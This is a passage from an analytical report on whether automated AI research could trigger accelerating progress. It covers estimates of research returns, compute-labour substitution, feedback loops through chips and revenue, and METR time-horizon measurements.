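| Compute | 3.7 times | 1.9 | 67% |

The split between labor and compute is partly guesswork. In 2024, OpenAI spent about $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute, so compute was 59% of the total. In a fuller count that includes stock given to research staff, compute's share is about 75%. Ho and Whitfill used the average of the two.

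OpenAI's research effort therefore grew by 0.33 × 1.2 + 0.67 × 1.9, or about 1.7 doublings a year. If algorithmic efficiency tripled each year, it doubled 1.6 times a year, which makes r about 0.95. The calculation leaves out AI systems that do research, because companies don't publish how much compute they use for that.

Any error in the rate of algorithmic progress carries over into r. With the same growth in effort, the main estimates of that rate give very different answers:

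| Growth of efficiency per year | r, counting staff and compute |
|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 0.35 |
| 2.5 times | 0.80 |
| 3 times | 0.95 |
| 3.5 times | 1.09 |
| 10 times | 2.00 |

The rates come from different periods, so the table shows only how sensitive r is to the rate used. Still, r crosses 1 between two of the most careful estimates, Ho and colleagues' threefold and Whitfill and colleagues' 3.5-fold, and the difference between them is much smaller than their margins of error.

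### The benchmark from the wider economy

The usual comparison comes from "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?", a 2020 paper by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb. For the United States as a whole, they measured progress by total factor productivity, the amount the economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital. They estimated the number of researchers by dividing investment in intellectual property by the earnings of highly educated workers.

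Between 1948 and 2014, productivity grew by 1.41% a year and research effort by 5.15%. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of 0.27, and Bloom and colleagues' method gave about 0.32. With an r of 0.32, research effort has to double about three times for productivity to double once. If AI research were like this, automating it would make progress jump in speed and then slow rapidly.

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) reanalysed the same data in *Estimating Idea Production* and got an r of about 0.25. But they also found that the data provide little evidence that research affects productivity at all. Both series rose so steadily that 67 years of figures give about as much information as three independent observations would on the separate effects of effort and difficulty. A statistical test could not rule out that the number of researchers had no effect. The low value of r is fairly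 reliable if research does drive productivity, but the reason to believe that it does has to come from other evidence or from theory.

Choosing the right measure of effort is also hard. Bloom and colleagues considered using the falling price of light as another case but gave up because the research behind it ranged from electric generators to fluorescent bulbs and LEDs, and they did not know how to add it all up.

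### Chess engines and other software

Software is closer to AI than the whole economy is, and the best data come from Stockfish, a free chess program whose developers record almost everything they do. Erdil and colleagues measured its progress from 2013 to 2024 by converting gains in playing strength into gains in speed. They counted about 100 Elo points as a doubling, because running the program on hardware twice as fast raises its rating by about that much. They measured research effort by the number of tests per day on the platform where developers try out proposed changes.

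The program's efficiency grew by 55% a year and the number of tests by 23%, so simple division gives an r of 2.4. A statistical model fitted to the whole series gives 0.825, with a standard error of 0.15. The first estimate implies an intelligence explosion, while the second implies that progress would slow down.

Dividing the growth rate of software by the growth rate of research effort works only when both rates are steady. Suppose the five programmers on a new project improve their software by 50% in the first year, 30% in the second and 20% in the third. Effort hasn't grown, so the division would make r infinite, even though progress is slowing. This error is likely in young fields with many easy improvements, and AI may be one of them.

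The estimate for chess is slightly below 1, but not by enough to exclude a value above 1. Unlike the data on the American economy, the chess data show that more effort brings faster progress, though only weakly. But developers may run more tests when an idea looks promising, in which case progress would be causing the effort. Erdil and colleagues could not correct for this.

They studied four other fields, using the number of people who had published papers on each subject as the measure of effort:

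| Field | Time for efficiency to double | Median r | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 9 months | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 11 months | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| SAT solvers (programs for logic problems) | 2 years | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Linear programming (a method of optimisation) | 6.3 years | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |

All four medians are above 1, but each rests on a single average rate of progress. Erdil and colleagues started with a broad range of possible values, from 0.03 to 37, and used that one rate to narrow it. With so little data, nobody can check whether the model fits. The doubling time for SAT solvers is especially rough, since it combines the traditional two-year doubling of Moore's law with another paper's remark that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware.

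Epoch AI gave the most weight to chess because its data were the best. Chess also measures the relevant kind of saving, since improvements to the chess engine Stockfish reduce the compute needed to run it, and a similar reduction for AI researchers would let a company run more of them on the same chips. The figures for computer vision measure the compute needed for training, and those for reinforcement learning measure how much experience a system needs. However, a chess engine is a small program with a single clear goal, and the chess estimate measures research effort in tests rather than people.

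### Estimates for AI itself

In a March 2025 report for Forethought, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson started from the computer vision figure of 1.4 and looked for other evidence. In a survey of many kinds of algorithm, the typical one became 28% more efficient each year on large problems. American programming employment and the number of computer science degrees grew by roughly 7% a year. Dividing the first growth rate by the second gives an r of about 4, though Eth and Davidson advise taking this estimate with "an especially large grain of salt".

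They then adjusted for what such figures omit. Better post-training and faster-running models multiply the gains from better training, which might raise r by up to a factor of two. New abilities that don't show up as efficiency might double it again. Their best guess was an r of 1 to 4, counting research labour as effort. They then lowered the range to between 0.5 and 2 to allow for a fixed stock of chips, because past researchers had a growing one.

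In proportional terms, 1 is exactly in the middle of that range. Eth and Davidson considered a software intelligence explosion reasonably likely, but their final estimate of r gives little reason to expect acceleration rather than slowdown. Most of the distance between the measured 1.4 and either end of the range comes from judgement rather than data.

Ho and Whitfill applied Erdil and colleagues' method to three fields of AI, measuring effort by the number of published papers. Their central estimates of r ran from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90% ranges were 0.73 to 2.09 for computer vision, 0.38 to 2.71 for reinforcement learning and 1.07 to 3.21 for language models. Taken at face value, the range for language models means r is very likely above 1 in the field that matters most.

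The OpenAI figures are a good reason to treat the estimate based on papers with caution. They also concern language models and assume a similar rate of progress, but they measure effort by staff and compute instead. This roughly halves r, to 0.95, so the choice between two imperfect measures of effort is enough to move r from above the threshold to below it.

### If only the labour grows

After full automation, better algorithms would increase the supply of AI researchers, but the chips available for experiments would stay the same. How much this reduces r depends on how far research relies on compute. Ho and Whitfill use a simple formula with the spending shares from OpenAI as exponents:

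effort = compute^0.67 × labour^0.33

Doubling both inputs doubles effort, but doubling labour alone raises it by only 26%. That is a third of a doubling on a log scale, so r for labour alone is a third of r for both inputs together. The central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 fall to between 0.4 and 0.6, and the OpenAI estimate falls to 0.3. The OpenAI estimate would exceed 1 after this correction only if the company's growth in effort had produced efficiency gains of more than 30-fold a year.

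Chan and colleagues calculate that progress would become ten times faster in about a year and a half, so that a year's worth of today's progress would take about five weeks. This assumes that r stays at Ho and Whitfill's central values and that no other bottleneck appears. If the correction for compute is applied and nothing else changes, each doubling of efficiency would take 46% longer than the one before, instead of 24% less time. If the first doubling took 4.5 months, the second would take 6.6 months and the third 9.6.

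The size of the correction is open to dispute. If better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs by the same factor as they multiply researchers, both inputs grow together and no correction is needed. The formula also might not hold if labour grew a thousandfold while the number of chips stayed the same.

The tenfold figure is also weak because it depends on λ and β separately, so even an exact value of r would not fix the date of a tenfold speed-up. The two exponents are hard to measure because, as Erdil and colleagues explain in their analysis of the American data, when effort and efficiency both grow steadily, researchers can estimate the ratio of the exponents but not their individual sizes. Ho and Whitfill consider their own values for λ unrealistic, and hope that the ratio is more reliable.

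### What the data leave out

The number of papers is a poor proxy for the number of researchers, because many of the people who train models at AI companies publish little. A paper count also leaves out how much compute the authors had.

Ideas also move between fields and organizations. The transformer, for example, uses residual connections, which carry signals past parts of a network and owe much to research on computer vision. A count of papers on language leaves out that work, and a count of OpenAI's staff and chips leaves out what OpenAI learned from universities and competitors.

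Leaving out research done elsewhere probably makes r look too low, because that effort has grown more slowly. Suppose half of the useful research behind OpenAI's progress came from universities, where effort grew by only half a doubling a year. Total effort would then have grown by about 1.1 doublings a year instead of 1.7, and r would be about 1.5 instead of 0.95. The university figures are invented, but nobody has good ones. However, Ho and Whitfill note that ideas from outside the leading companies may be much less useful, because they often don't work at the largest scale.

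Other omissions make r look too low. Most estimates cover only pretraining and leave out gains from post-training and from tools that let models search the web or run programs. Ho and Whitfill also had to assume that efficiency grew at a constant rate, although reasoning models may have sped up that growth.

Growth in compute creates an error in the other direction. If Gundlach and colleagues are right that much of the measured gain in efficiency comes from larger training runs, that part of the gain would stop when the runs stopped growing. Chan and colleagues agree that this makes r look higher than it would be in an explosion on fixed chips.

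Even perfect data on past research might be a poor guide to the effects of automation. Economists built the growth model for economies in which research effort rises by a few percent a year, while automation could multiply it by a thousand in a few years. Taken literally, the model implies that enough researchers could make any amount of progress in five minutes. In reality, they would have to wait for experiments to finish, and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. The economist Phil Trammell has proposed a version in which the current quality of software limits how much extra researchers can add at any one time. This version is more realistic, but Ho and Whitfill warn that its parameters are harder to estimate.

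The value of extra intelligence also affects r. If smarter researchers are worth far more than additional ones, r is higher than it looks. But if progress means making AI smarter, rather than reducing the compute needed to train it, past progress was slower than the efficiency figures suggest, and r is lower.

### Experiments that could move the estimate

Ho and Whitfill think more statistical analysis of the same records would add little, and they propose experiments instead. One is to train models with different combinations of old and new algorithms and data, to measure how much progress comes from data alone. If most of it does, they would consider a software intelligence explosion less likely, though AI systems might also learn to produce better data. Another is to check whether algorithms that work in small training runs also work in large ones. If they usually do, automated researchers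 could make progress using small training runs.

Two studies come close to these proposals. Patel and Han's comparison of old and new data and Gundlach and colleagues' scaling experiments both found small-scale progress of between 1.5-fold and 1.6-fold a year. If effort grew as fast as OpenAI's, r would be about 0.4, even before any correction for compute. But both studies used small models and covered periods that began before OpenAI's recent expansion, when effort may have grown more slowly. They are evidence that r would be lower if training runs stopped growing, but they don't give a reliable value for it.

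Ho and Whitfill's most direct idea is to give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and see how many improvements they find, but neither study tested it. Random choice matters because companies normally give the most compute to people and projects that already look promising.

The result could be decisive. Suppose that doubling both staff and chips doubles the number of improvements a team finds, and that r for the two inputs together is somewhere between 1.2 and 1.9. The table shows what would follow if one group of teams had ten times as much compute as another, with equally good staff:

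| Improvements found with ten times the compute | r for labour alone |
|---|---|
| Less than 1.5 times as many | Above 1 |
| Between 1.5 and 3 times as many | Could be on either side of 1 |
| More than 3 times as many | Below 1 |

Ho and Whitfill's assumption about OpenAI implies about 4.7 times as many. A company could test this with a few dozen researchers, but it would have to count improvements carefully, because one advance like the transformer is worth more than many small adjustments. The result would also apply only to a ratio of staff to chips close to today's.

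Cost is a greater obstacle for the experiments on scale, because testing whether an algorithm works at the largest scale requires a training run of that size, and only a few companies can afford one.

*An apple picking model for AI R&D*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, is more pessimistic. It argues that experiments over the next year or two would involve AI systems that can't yet do all of the research, and that these systems' contribution would run into diminishing returns even if that of later, more capable systems didn't. This is a fair warning about experiments in which AI agents do the research. It applies less to experiments with human researchers, which could measure how much research depends on compute and data without waiting for full automation.

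Chan and colleagues want companies to report how they divide research spending between people, compute for experiments and compute to run AI researchers. With those figures and a good measure of efficiency, anyone could repeat the OpenAI calculation every year. Unusual years would be the most informative. If a company stopped hiring for a year, or a shipment of chips arrived six months late, effort and efficiency would no longer rise together, and analysts could see how much each input had been contributing.

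## Whether compute limits the loop or feeds it

Prices change every year, so they provide evidence more often than hiring freezes or late shipments, which are rare. Computing power has become far cheaper relative to researchers' wages, and Whitfill and Wu used AI companies' response to estimate how easily compute and labour can replace each other. If compute and labour are good substitutes, a company should respond to cheaper compute by buying much more of it per employee. If research needs them in fixed proportions, as a haulage firm needs one driver per lorry, the amount of compute per employee should hardly change.

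Their equation is:

ln(research compute / staff) = constant + σ × ln(wage / price of compute)

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution. When the price of compute relative to labour halves, a company multiplies its compute per employee by 2^σ, so compute per employee doubles if σ is 1 and stays the same if σ is 0. The equation assumes that each company picks the cheapest mix of labour and compute for the amount of research it wants.

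### Two answers from the same purchases

Whitfill and Wu gathered figures on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Anthropic's figures begin in 2022 and DeepSeek's in 2023, so most of the 27 yearly observations come from the other two. The headcounts don't separate researchers from other staff. The wage figures come partly from company accounts and partly from job advertisements and salary websites. Compute prices are based on the cost of renting the chips each company probably used. Data on research compute was the hardest to find. Whitfill and Wu used a press report that OpenAI had spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company and year.

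They then estimated σ using two versions of their model. The compute version assumes that the absolute amount of research compute matters. The frontier version assumes that useful experiments must grow in scale with the company's largest models, so research compute matters only relative to training compute.

| | Compute version | Frontier version |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated σ | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| Standard error, allowing for poor data | 0.66 | 0.42 |
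| Labour and compute are | good substitutes | needed in nearly fixed proportions |

A negative elasticity is impossible in this model, so the frontier estimate is effectively zero. The gap between the two estimates is too large for noise to explain. Within two standard errors, the compute version ranges from about 1.3 to 3.9 and the frontier version from about −0.9 to 0.7. These ranges lie on opposite sides of 1, and an elasticity below 1 means that a shortage of compute caps the speed of research.

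An invented example shows how the same purchases can yield both answers. Suppose that over a year wages stay the same, the price of compute halves, and the company quadruples both the compute in its largest training run and the compute it uses per researcher. In the compute version, the price halved and compute per researcher quadrupled, so σ is 2. In the frontier version, an experiment needs four times the compute at half the price, so it costs twice as much. Each researcher still runs the same number of experiments despite the higher price, so σ is 0.

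The choice between the versions matters a great deal for an explosion on a fixed stock of chips, which Whitfill and Wu define as explosive growth in the quality of algorithms. If σ is above 1, AI labour can make up for missing compute, and an explosion requires r, counting only labour as effort, to exceed 1. If σ is exactly 1, r must first be scaled down by labour's share, as in Ho and Whitfill's correction. If σ is below 1, an explosion would require ideas to get easier to find as research goes on. If they did, human researchers could set off an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible.

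Better algorithms could still overcome the limit set by a low σ if they reduced the compute needed per experiment as fast as they increased the number of AI researchers. This doesn't happen in the frontier version, because the company also uses the better algorithms to train a better model, and experiments then have to scale up with that model. The company could avoid this by keeping its largest model fixed for a while and using the compute it saves to run more experiments.

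### Why the figures cannot settle it

Training runs grew as compute got cheaper, so it is hard to tell which of the two changes companies were responding to. Whitfill and Wu mention one argument for the frontier version. If the compute version were right, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed its estimate of σ, but the estimate changed a great deal. This argument is weakened by the fact that the estimate could also change if both versions were wrong. Companies may also hire staff and rent chips at the same time because they expect a breakthrough, which would wrongly appear in the equation as a response to prices.

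The assumption of a fixed ratio of research to training compute is a bigger problem. It implies that the number of frontier-sized experiments a company could run stayed the same throughout the years studied. Whitfill and Wu warn that if the true ratio changed a lot, the frontier estimate could be badly wrong.

Later figures make the assumption look doubtful. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, used stock-market filings from two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, alongside an earlier estimate for OpenAI:

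| Company | R&D compute spending | Share on final training runs | Other R&D compute per dollar of final training |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% | $9.40 |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% | $7.10 |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% | $3.40 |

Whitfill and Wu had assumed about 33 cents in the last column. An error in the level would not matter if the ratio were constant across companies and over time, but it varies almost threefold between companies. The other spending includes experiments, the generation of artificial training data, and models that never reach the public. Denain and Wu also point out that experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so experiments probably account for a smaller share of the calculations than of the spending. The frontier version depends on whether frontier-sized experiments are becoming scarcer. Several years of figures would show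 this, but each company's figures cover only about a year.

Frontier-sized experiments are probably becoming scarcer for the world as a whole. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, while the world's stock of AI computing power has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At those rates, the number of frontier-sized training runs that the world's chips could perform at once falls by about a third each year. This supports Forethought's point that such experiments have become scarcer without slowing algorithmic progress.

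One explanation is that researchers learn from small experiments. In the frontier version, a researcher who can predict the result of a full-sized run from one a thousandth of the size can run a thousand times as many useful experiments with the same compute. Whitfill and Wu treat this skill as constant. If AI systems were much better than people at making such predictions, a shortage of compute would hold them back far less than the estimate of zero suggests.

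### How to measure substitution directly

Cunningham and colleagues suggest an experiment like Ho and Whitfill's, but with staff numbers as well as compute set at random. This would be expensive, and varying the amount of AI labour instead of the number of people would be cheaper. A survey would be cheapest. It would ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, and twice as much of both.

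There is a simple way to read the answers. Multiply the gain from doubling researchers by the gain from doubling compute, and compare the product with the gain from doubling both. If the product is larger, labour and compute are good substitutes (σ above 1). If it is smaller, each is short of the other. The table applies the production function from the bottleneck argument with equal weights on labour and compute:

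| σ | Twice the researchers | Twice the compute | Product | Twice as much of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 1.47 times | 1.47 times | 2.15 | 2 times |
| 1 | 1.41 times | 1.41 times | 2.00 | 2 times |
| 0.5 | 1.33 times | 1.33 times | 1.78 | 2 times |
| 0.1 | 1.08 times | 1.08 times | 1.17 | 2 times |

Even rough answers could separate Whitfill and Wu's two estimates, since a manager should notice the difference between a gain of 47% and one of 8%, but they could not separate 1 from 0.9. Managers would also be guessing, and even an accurate guess about a doubling of AI labour may not predict the effect of a thousandfold increase. To choose between the compute and frontier versions, managers would have to answer the same questions twice, once supposing that the company's largest model stays the same size and once supposing that it becomes ten times larger. If the answers differ sharply,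 experiments have to grow with the frontier.

Cunningham and colleagues quote a July 2026 statement from OpenAI that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference (running AI systems that write code for its staff) had grown 100-fold in six months. That is a doubling about every 27 days. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* lists a similar finding from October, that the value of OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents was doubling roughly every month.

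This growth is weak evidence for either side so far, because both would expect a useful new tool to spread quickly from almost nothing. A share that starts at 1% and doubles every month would pass 100% in under seven months, so the growth must level off soon. If the share stalled while still small, even as the AI systems kept improving, that would suggest experiments are the scarce input.

### How AI could add to the supply of compute

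We have so far assumed a fixed stock of chips, which makes compute an input from outside the loop. AI could bring compute into the loop by improving chips or by generating revenue to buy more of them.

In the loop through chips, AI systems help engineers design chips that do more calculations per dollar, or help factories produce more chips. AI companies then get more compute from the same budget and use it to run more experiments, train larger models and run more AI researchers. This leads to better AI systems, which can then help improve chip design and production further.

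Forethought treats chip technology and chip production as separate loops, and puts the odds that each could sustain accelerating progress by itself at about 65% and 80%, compared with 50% for software. These odds are judgements, but their order is plausible. Research on chips has had high returns in the past, and making twice as many chips requires twice the factories, materials and workers, but no new ideas. The order is probably reversed for speed, with software fastest and chip production slowest, because someone can change a program in an afternoon, whereas a new factory takes years to build.

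In the loop through revenue, better AI systems earn more, and the company spends the income on chips and data to train still more capable systems, which earn more again. Cunningham and colleagues point out that this loop could in principle accelerate without any improvement in algorithms. It can work for a single company or for the whole economy, where higher output pays for more investment. They think the single-company loop is "self-evidently already occurring". Customers also produce data by using AI systems, which adds another path to the loop. Hardly any figures exist on what companies spend on data.

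Once chips are part of the loop, the ceilings in the bottleneck argument can rise. With 3.3 times the chips, for example, a ceiling of 5.7 times today's speed would rise to about 19 times. In the frontier version, however, extra chips raise the ceiling only if companies use them for more experiments rather than for larger models.

### When weak loops combine

In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) worked out when a network of such loops leads to explosive growth. They concluded that the loops between fields of research and the loop through the economy must together be strong enough to overcome diminishing returns, but that no single loop has to be strong enough alone.

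The table uses invented numbers and assumes there are only two sectors, software and chips. It shows how much a 10% rise in either sector's level would add to each sector's yearly improvement.

| | Yearly improvement in software | Yearly improvement in chips |
|---|---|---|
| Software 10% better | 6% larger | 5% larger |
| Chips 10% better | 5% larger | 6% larger |

For steady exponential growth, software that is 10% better has to improve by a 10% larger amount each year. If chips stay fixed, its yearly improvement is only 6% larger, so growth slows. The same is true of chips if software stays fixed. But if both get 10% better, each sector's yearly improvement is 11% larger, with 6% coming from its own progress and 5% from the other sector's. That is slightly more than the 10% needed, so growth speeds up.

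Suppose the first doubling takes 12 months. If only software improves, the second would take about 16 months and the third about 21. If both sectors improve together, the second would take 11.2 months and the third 10.4.

The general condition uses a matrix, M, in which each entry is the percentage change in one input's yearly improvement when another input rises by 1%. As Cunningham and colleagues summarise the result, there is self-sustaining acceleration when:

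largest eigenvalue of M > 1

An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix scales a list of numbers whose proportions it leaves unchanged. In the example, the matrix is:

M = [0.6 0.5; 0.5 0.6]

The matrix has 0.6 for each sector's effect on itself and 0.5 for its effect on the other. Equal rises of 10% in software and chips therefore raise the yearly improvements in both by 11%, so the largest eigenvalue is 1.1. Without the cross-effects, it is 0.6. For two sectors that would each slow down alone, the largest eigenvalue exceeds 1 when the product of the two cross-effects (0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25) is greater than the product of the amounts by which each sector's effect on itself falls short of 1 (0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16).

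This limits what measurements of r can refute. An r below 1 for software would be strong evidence against an explosion driven by software alone, but AI progress as a whole could still accelerate through gains in chips and funding. In a simple simulation by Davidson and colleagues, fully automated software research and 5% automation in other sectors produced a singularity, meaning infinite growth, within six years. Bottlenecks did not prevent this as long as AI took over further tasks quickly enough.

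Sceptics doubt that this proviso holds. The simulation also assumes that software research is already fully automated, so its six years begin only once a company achieves that. The matrix covers algorithms, data and three uses of compute, which gives it 25 entries, and most of them have not been measured. Cunningham and colleagues simplify the problem by grouping the loops, but they still count five elasticities to estimate beyond those in the core loop, including how much more a company earns, or an economy produces, when AI gets better. Until someone measures these, the result shows how an explosion could happen, but not how likely one is.

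### How fast compute is growing

If the loops through chips and revenue were already accelerating, the growth rate of compute should be rising. According to Epoch AI, it has fallen. The computing power of newly added AI chips grew about sixfold in 2023, when ChatGPT set off a rush to buy Nvidia's new H100 chips, but has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Signs of a further slowdown are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between generations of chips.

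This figure is lower than the 3.3-fold growth in the total stock partly because it measures only new additions. The stock includes every chip since 2022, and the surge of 2023 raised its average growth. If new additions keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the stock's growth will eventually settle at the same rate.

The leading companies have increased their compute faster than the world's supply has grown by taking a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 100,000 H100 chips at the end of 2023, 400,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025, growing about fourfold a year. OpenAI and Anthropic together probably used 15–20% of the world's working AI compute by then. If they start with 20% and quadruple their compute each year while the world's stock triples, they will have about 80% within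 five years. After that, their compute can grow only as fast as the world's supply.

Several delays limit that supply. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* identifies advanced packaging (joining the parts of a chip together) and high-speed memory, rather than the processors themselves, as the bottlenecks in chip production in 2025. An AI system that designed a better processor would not have relieved either shortage. Chips then have to be installed, which took the cloud company CoreWeave about three months in early 2025 and only weeks by the end of the year.

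Buildings and power take longer. Companies added 25 gigawatts of planned data centres in the United States in the last quarter of 2025, about half as much as in the previous quarter, according to figures from the research firm Wood Mackenzie cited by Uptime Intelligence (2026). The property firm CBRE found that capacity under construction in North America's main markets fell from 6.4 to 6 gigawatts over the year. Local opposition adds to the delay, and led companies to cancel at least 20 American projects in the first three months of 2026. Yet the record for computing power in a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI.

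Capital may become the tightest limit. Investment in AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of the world's output. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. Chips give roughly 30% more computing power per dollar each year, so fourfold growth in the world's compute would require investment to more than double annually. Epoch AI concludes that such growth could continue only if AI greatly sped up economic growth, which is the economy-wide loop that Davidson and colleagues describe.

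### Which loop would show up first

The loop through revenue could show up within a year, because companies and analysts publish sales and spending every quarter and chips start work soon after delivery. Its first link is already visible at Anthropic. Its annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Its compute spending was around $3 billion that quarter and was due to double in the next, according to press reports cited by Epoch AI. It reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, according to Epoch AI. Over the longer run, Anthropic's compute spending has grown fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold.

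Investors have supplied much of the money, however. In 2025, Anthropic spent about $9.7 billion and earned $4.5 billion in revenue, according to projections that Epoch AI cites. Spending investors' money reflects what they expect AI to earn, and the company's growth could stop if they changed their minds. By 2026 the loop was closer to paying for itself. Anthropic's annualised revenue was reportedly near $45 billion in May, slightly more than the annualised cost of its compute in the third quarter.

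Money also buys less computing power when companies compete for the same chips. The price of renting chips rose about 30% in the first months of 2026. If AI revenue keeps rising quickly while additions of computing power still grow only 2.5-fold a year, the money is paying for higher prices or a larger share of existing chips for AI companies, and the loop is not accelerating for the industry as a whole. If additions grow much faster than that for four quarters in a row, the loop is probably getting stronger.

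The link from extra compute to faster research is harder to see. Much of the new compute serves customers, and any research speed-up at Anthropic could come from the new compute used for experiments rather than from AI labour. Outsiders could distinguish these causes only if companies published their research compute separately every quarter.

Better chip design would take longer to detect, because a new generation of chips takes about two years and a single good one could be luck. Nvidia's H100 first appears in Epoch AI's sales figures in the third quarter of 2022 and its successor, the B200, in the fourth quarter of 2024. The next generation, Rubin, had only recently begun shipping by October 2026. If AI systems were making chip research much more productive, the yearly gain in computing power per dollar should rise above its 30% baseline and stay higher for at least two generations, which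 would take until about 2030 to confirm.

A rise in shipments does not by itself show that chips are improving faster. The total computing power of the Google TPU chips shipped by its partner Broadcom doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, but the number of chips rose by about 65%, so computing power per chip rose by only about 21%. The loop through chip production would take the longest to appear, since AI would first have to speed up the building of factories and power plants, and those factories would then have to supply the chips for the next round.

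## How much AI research AI can do

Every loop described so far has a step where AI systems do research, so the loop's strength depends on how much of that research they can do. There are three kinds of evidence about this.

Tests give AI systems research tasks and compare the results with those of human experts. They show what a system can do on a well-defined task, but not whether it makes a research team faster. Productivity studies aim to measure uplift, the factor by which AI tools multiply what a researcher gets done. They compare people's work with and without AI, so they include the time spent instructing the AI and correcting its mistakes. Company records cover real research, but the results depend on how the company counts the work.

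### Early tests

OpenAI's MLE-bench, from October 2024, consists of 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where data scientists compete to build the most accurate model. The best AI system at the time did well enough for a medal in about 17% of them. PaperBench, from 2025, tests whether AI systems can reproduce the results of 20 machine-learning papers by writing all the code themselves. The best system scored 21%. Researchers with doctoral training scored 41% on three of the papers.

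METR's RE-Bench, from November 2024, has seven research engineering problems, such as making a program run faster. With two hours for each problem, the best AI agents scored about four times as high as human experts. With eight hours the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours they scored about twice as high as the agents. The agents made quick progress at first and then stopped improving, so a short test would have been misleading about who was better at research.

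### How the time horizon works

METR's time horizon puts many different tasks on one scale. METR has skilled people attempt each task and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs an AI system on the same tasks and fits a curve to its successes and failures. In simplified notation:

chance of success = 1 / [1 + (t/h)^s]

Here t is the time a skilled human needs, h is the system's 50% time horizon, and s describes how steeply its success rate falls as tasks get longer. Suppose h is eight hours and s is 1. The system has an 89% chance of completing a one-hour task, 80% for a two-hour task and 20% for a 32-hour task, so its 80% time horizon is two hours. If s is 0.6, the 50% horizon is still eight hours, but the 80% horizon is about 48 minutes. A long 50% horizon is therefore weak evidence that a system is reliable.

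METR first estimated, in March 2025, that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models with a larger set of tasks. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* calculates from the new figures that the horizon had doubled about every 3.5 months since 2024, growing roughly tenfold a year. Some readers replied that the 80% horizon had grown more slowly than the 50% horizon in the latest models, which could mean that measurement noise had inflated the newest results.

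Ajeya Cotra of METR gives two of those results in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours, and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had one of about 12 hours. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by November 2026, when METR updated its chart, models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon was doubling every 3.6 months.

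### Why the horizon is getting harder to measure

METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), acknowledges that these capabilities have become harder to measure, mainly because there are too few long tasks. Most of the tasks used to estimate the original horizon took people eight hours or less, and by early 2026 the best models could do nearly all of even the larger set. When a model fails very few tasks, it is hard to estimate the task length at which its success rate would fall to 50%. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, which covers more than a year of progress at the recent pace.

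The November update adds much longer tasks, but the human times for these are often estimates, because it is expensive to have several experts spend weeks on the same problem. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyses METR's data to see how much errors in the human times matter. If the recorded times were all too long or too short by as much as people typically differ from each other, every horizon would be wrong by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The doubling time could still be distorted if METR's harder tasks attracted better human experts, a possibility that has not been tested.

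The scale may also be uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Among tasks that take humans between two and 30 minutes, the longer ones were hardly any more difficult for AI. Extending the horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains. This may account for some of the rapid doublings around 2024, but it can't explain the whole trend, because the horizon has kept doubling quickly far beyond 30 minutes.

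Horizons on real work are much shorter. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), OpenAI's agents completed 46% of delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October, without anyone stepping in. This puts their 50% horizon at a few hours, less than a tenth of the working-week horizon from METR's test. The writer Ramez Naam (2026) compares 80% horizons in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* and finds that estimates extrapolated from benchmark scores are 33 times as long as the horizon inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one inside Google.

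Part of this gap may come from how people estimate human time. METR mostly timed contractors who were new to each task, whereas an OpenAI researcher already knows the code and could do the same work faster. Test tasks also come with complete instructions and a clear way to check the answer, which much research lacks. The gap is a good reason not to assume that an AI with a one-week horizon can replace a researcher for a week. It is weaker evidence about how fast horizons are growing, since horizons on real work could be much shorter and still double at the same rate.

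### Choosing experiments

If compute for experiments is scarce, an AI researcher has to choose its experiments well. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) designed *TasteVal* to measure this ability separately from programming. It has eight tasks, including selecting training data and defending a model against hostile prompts. The AI system under test proposes experiments and interprets the results, while a second system, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes and runs the code. Each attempt gets 40 hours on one H100 chip.

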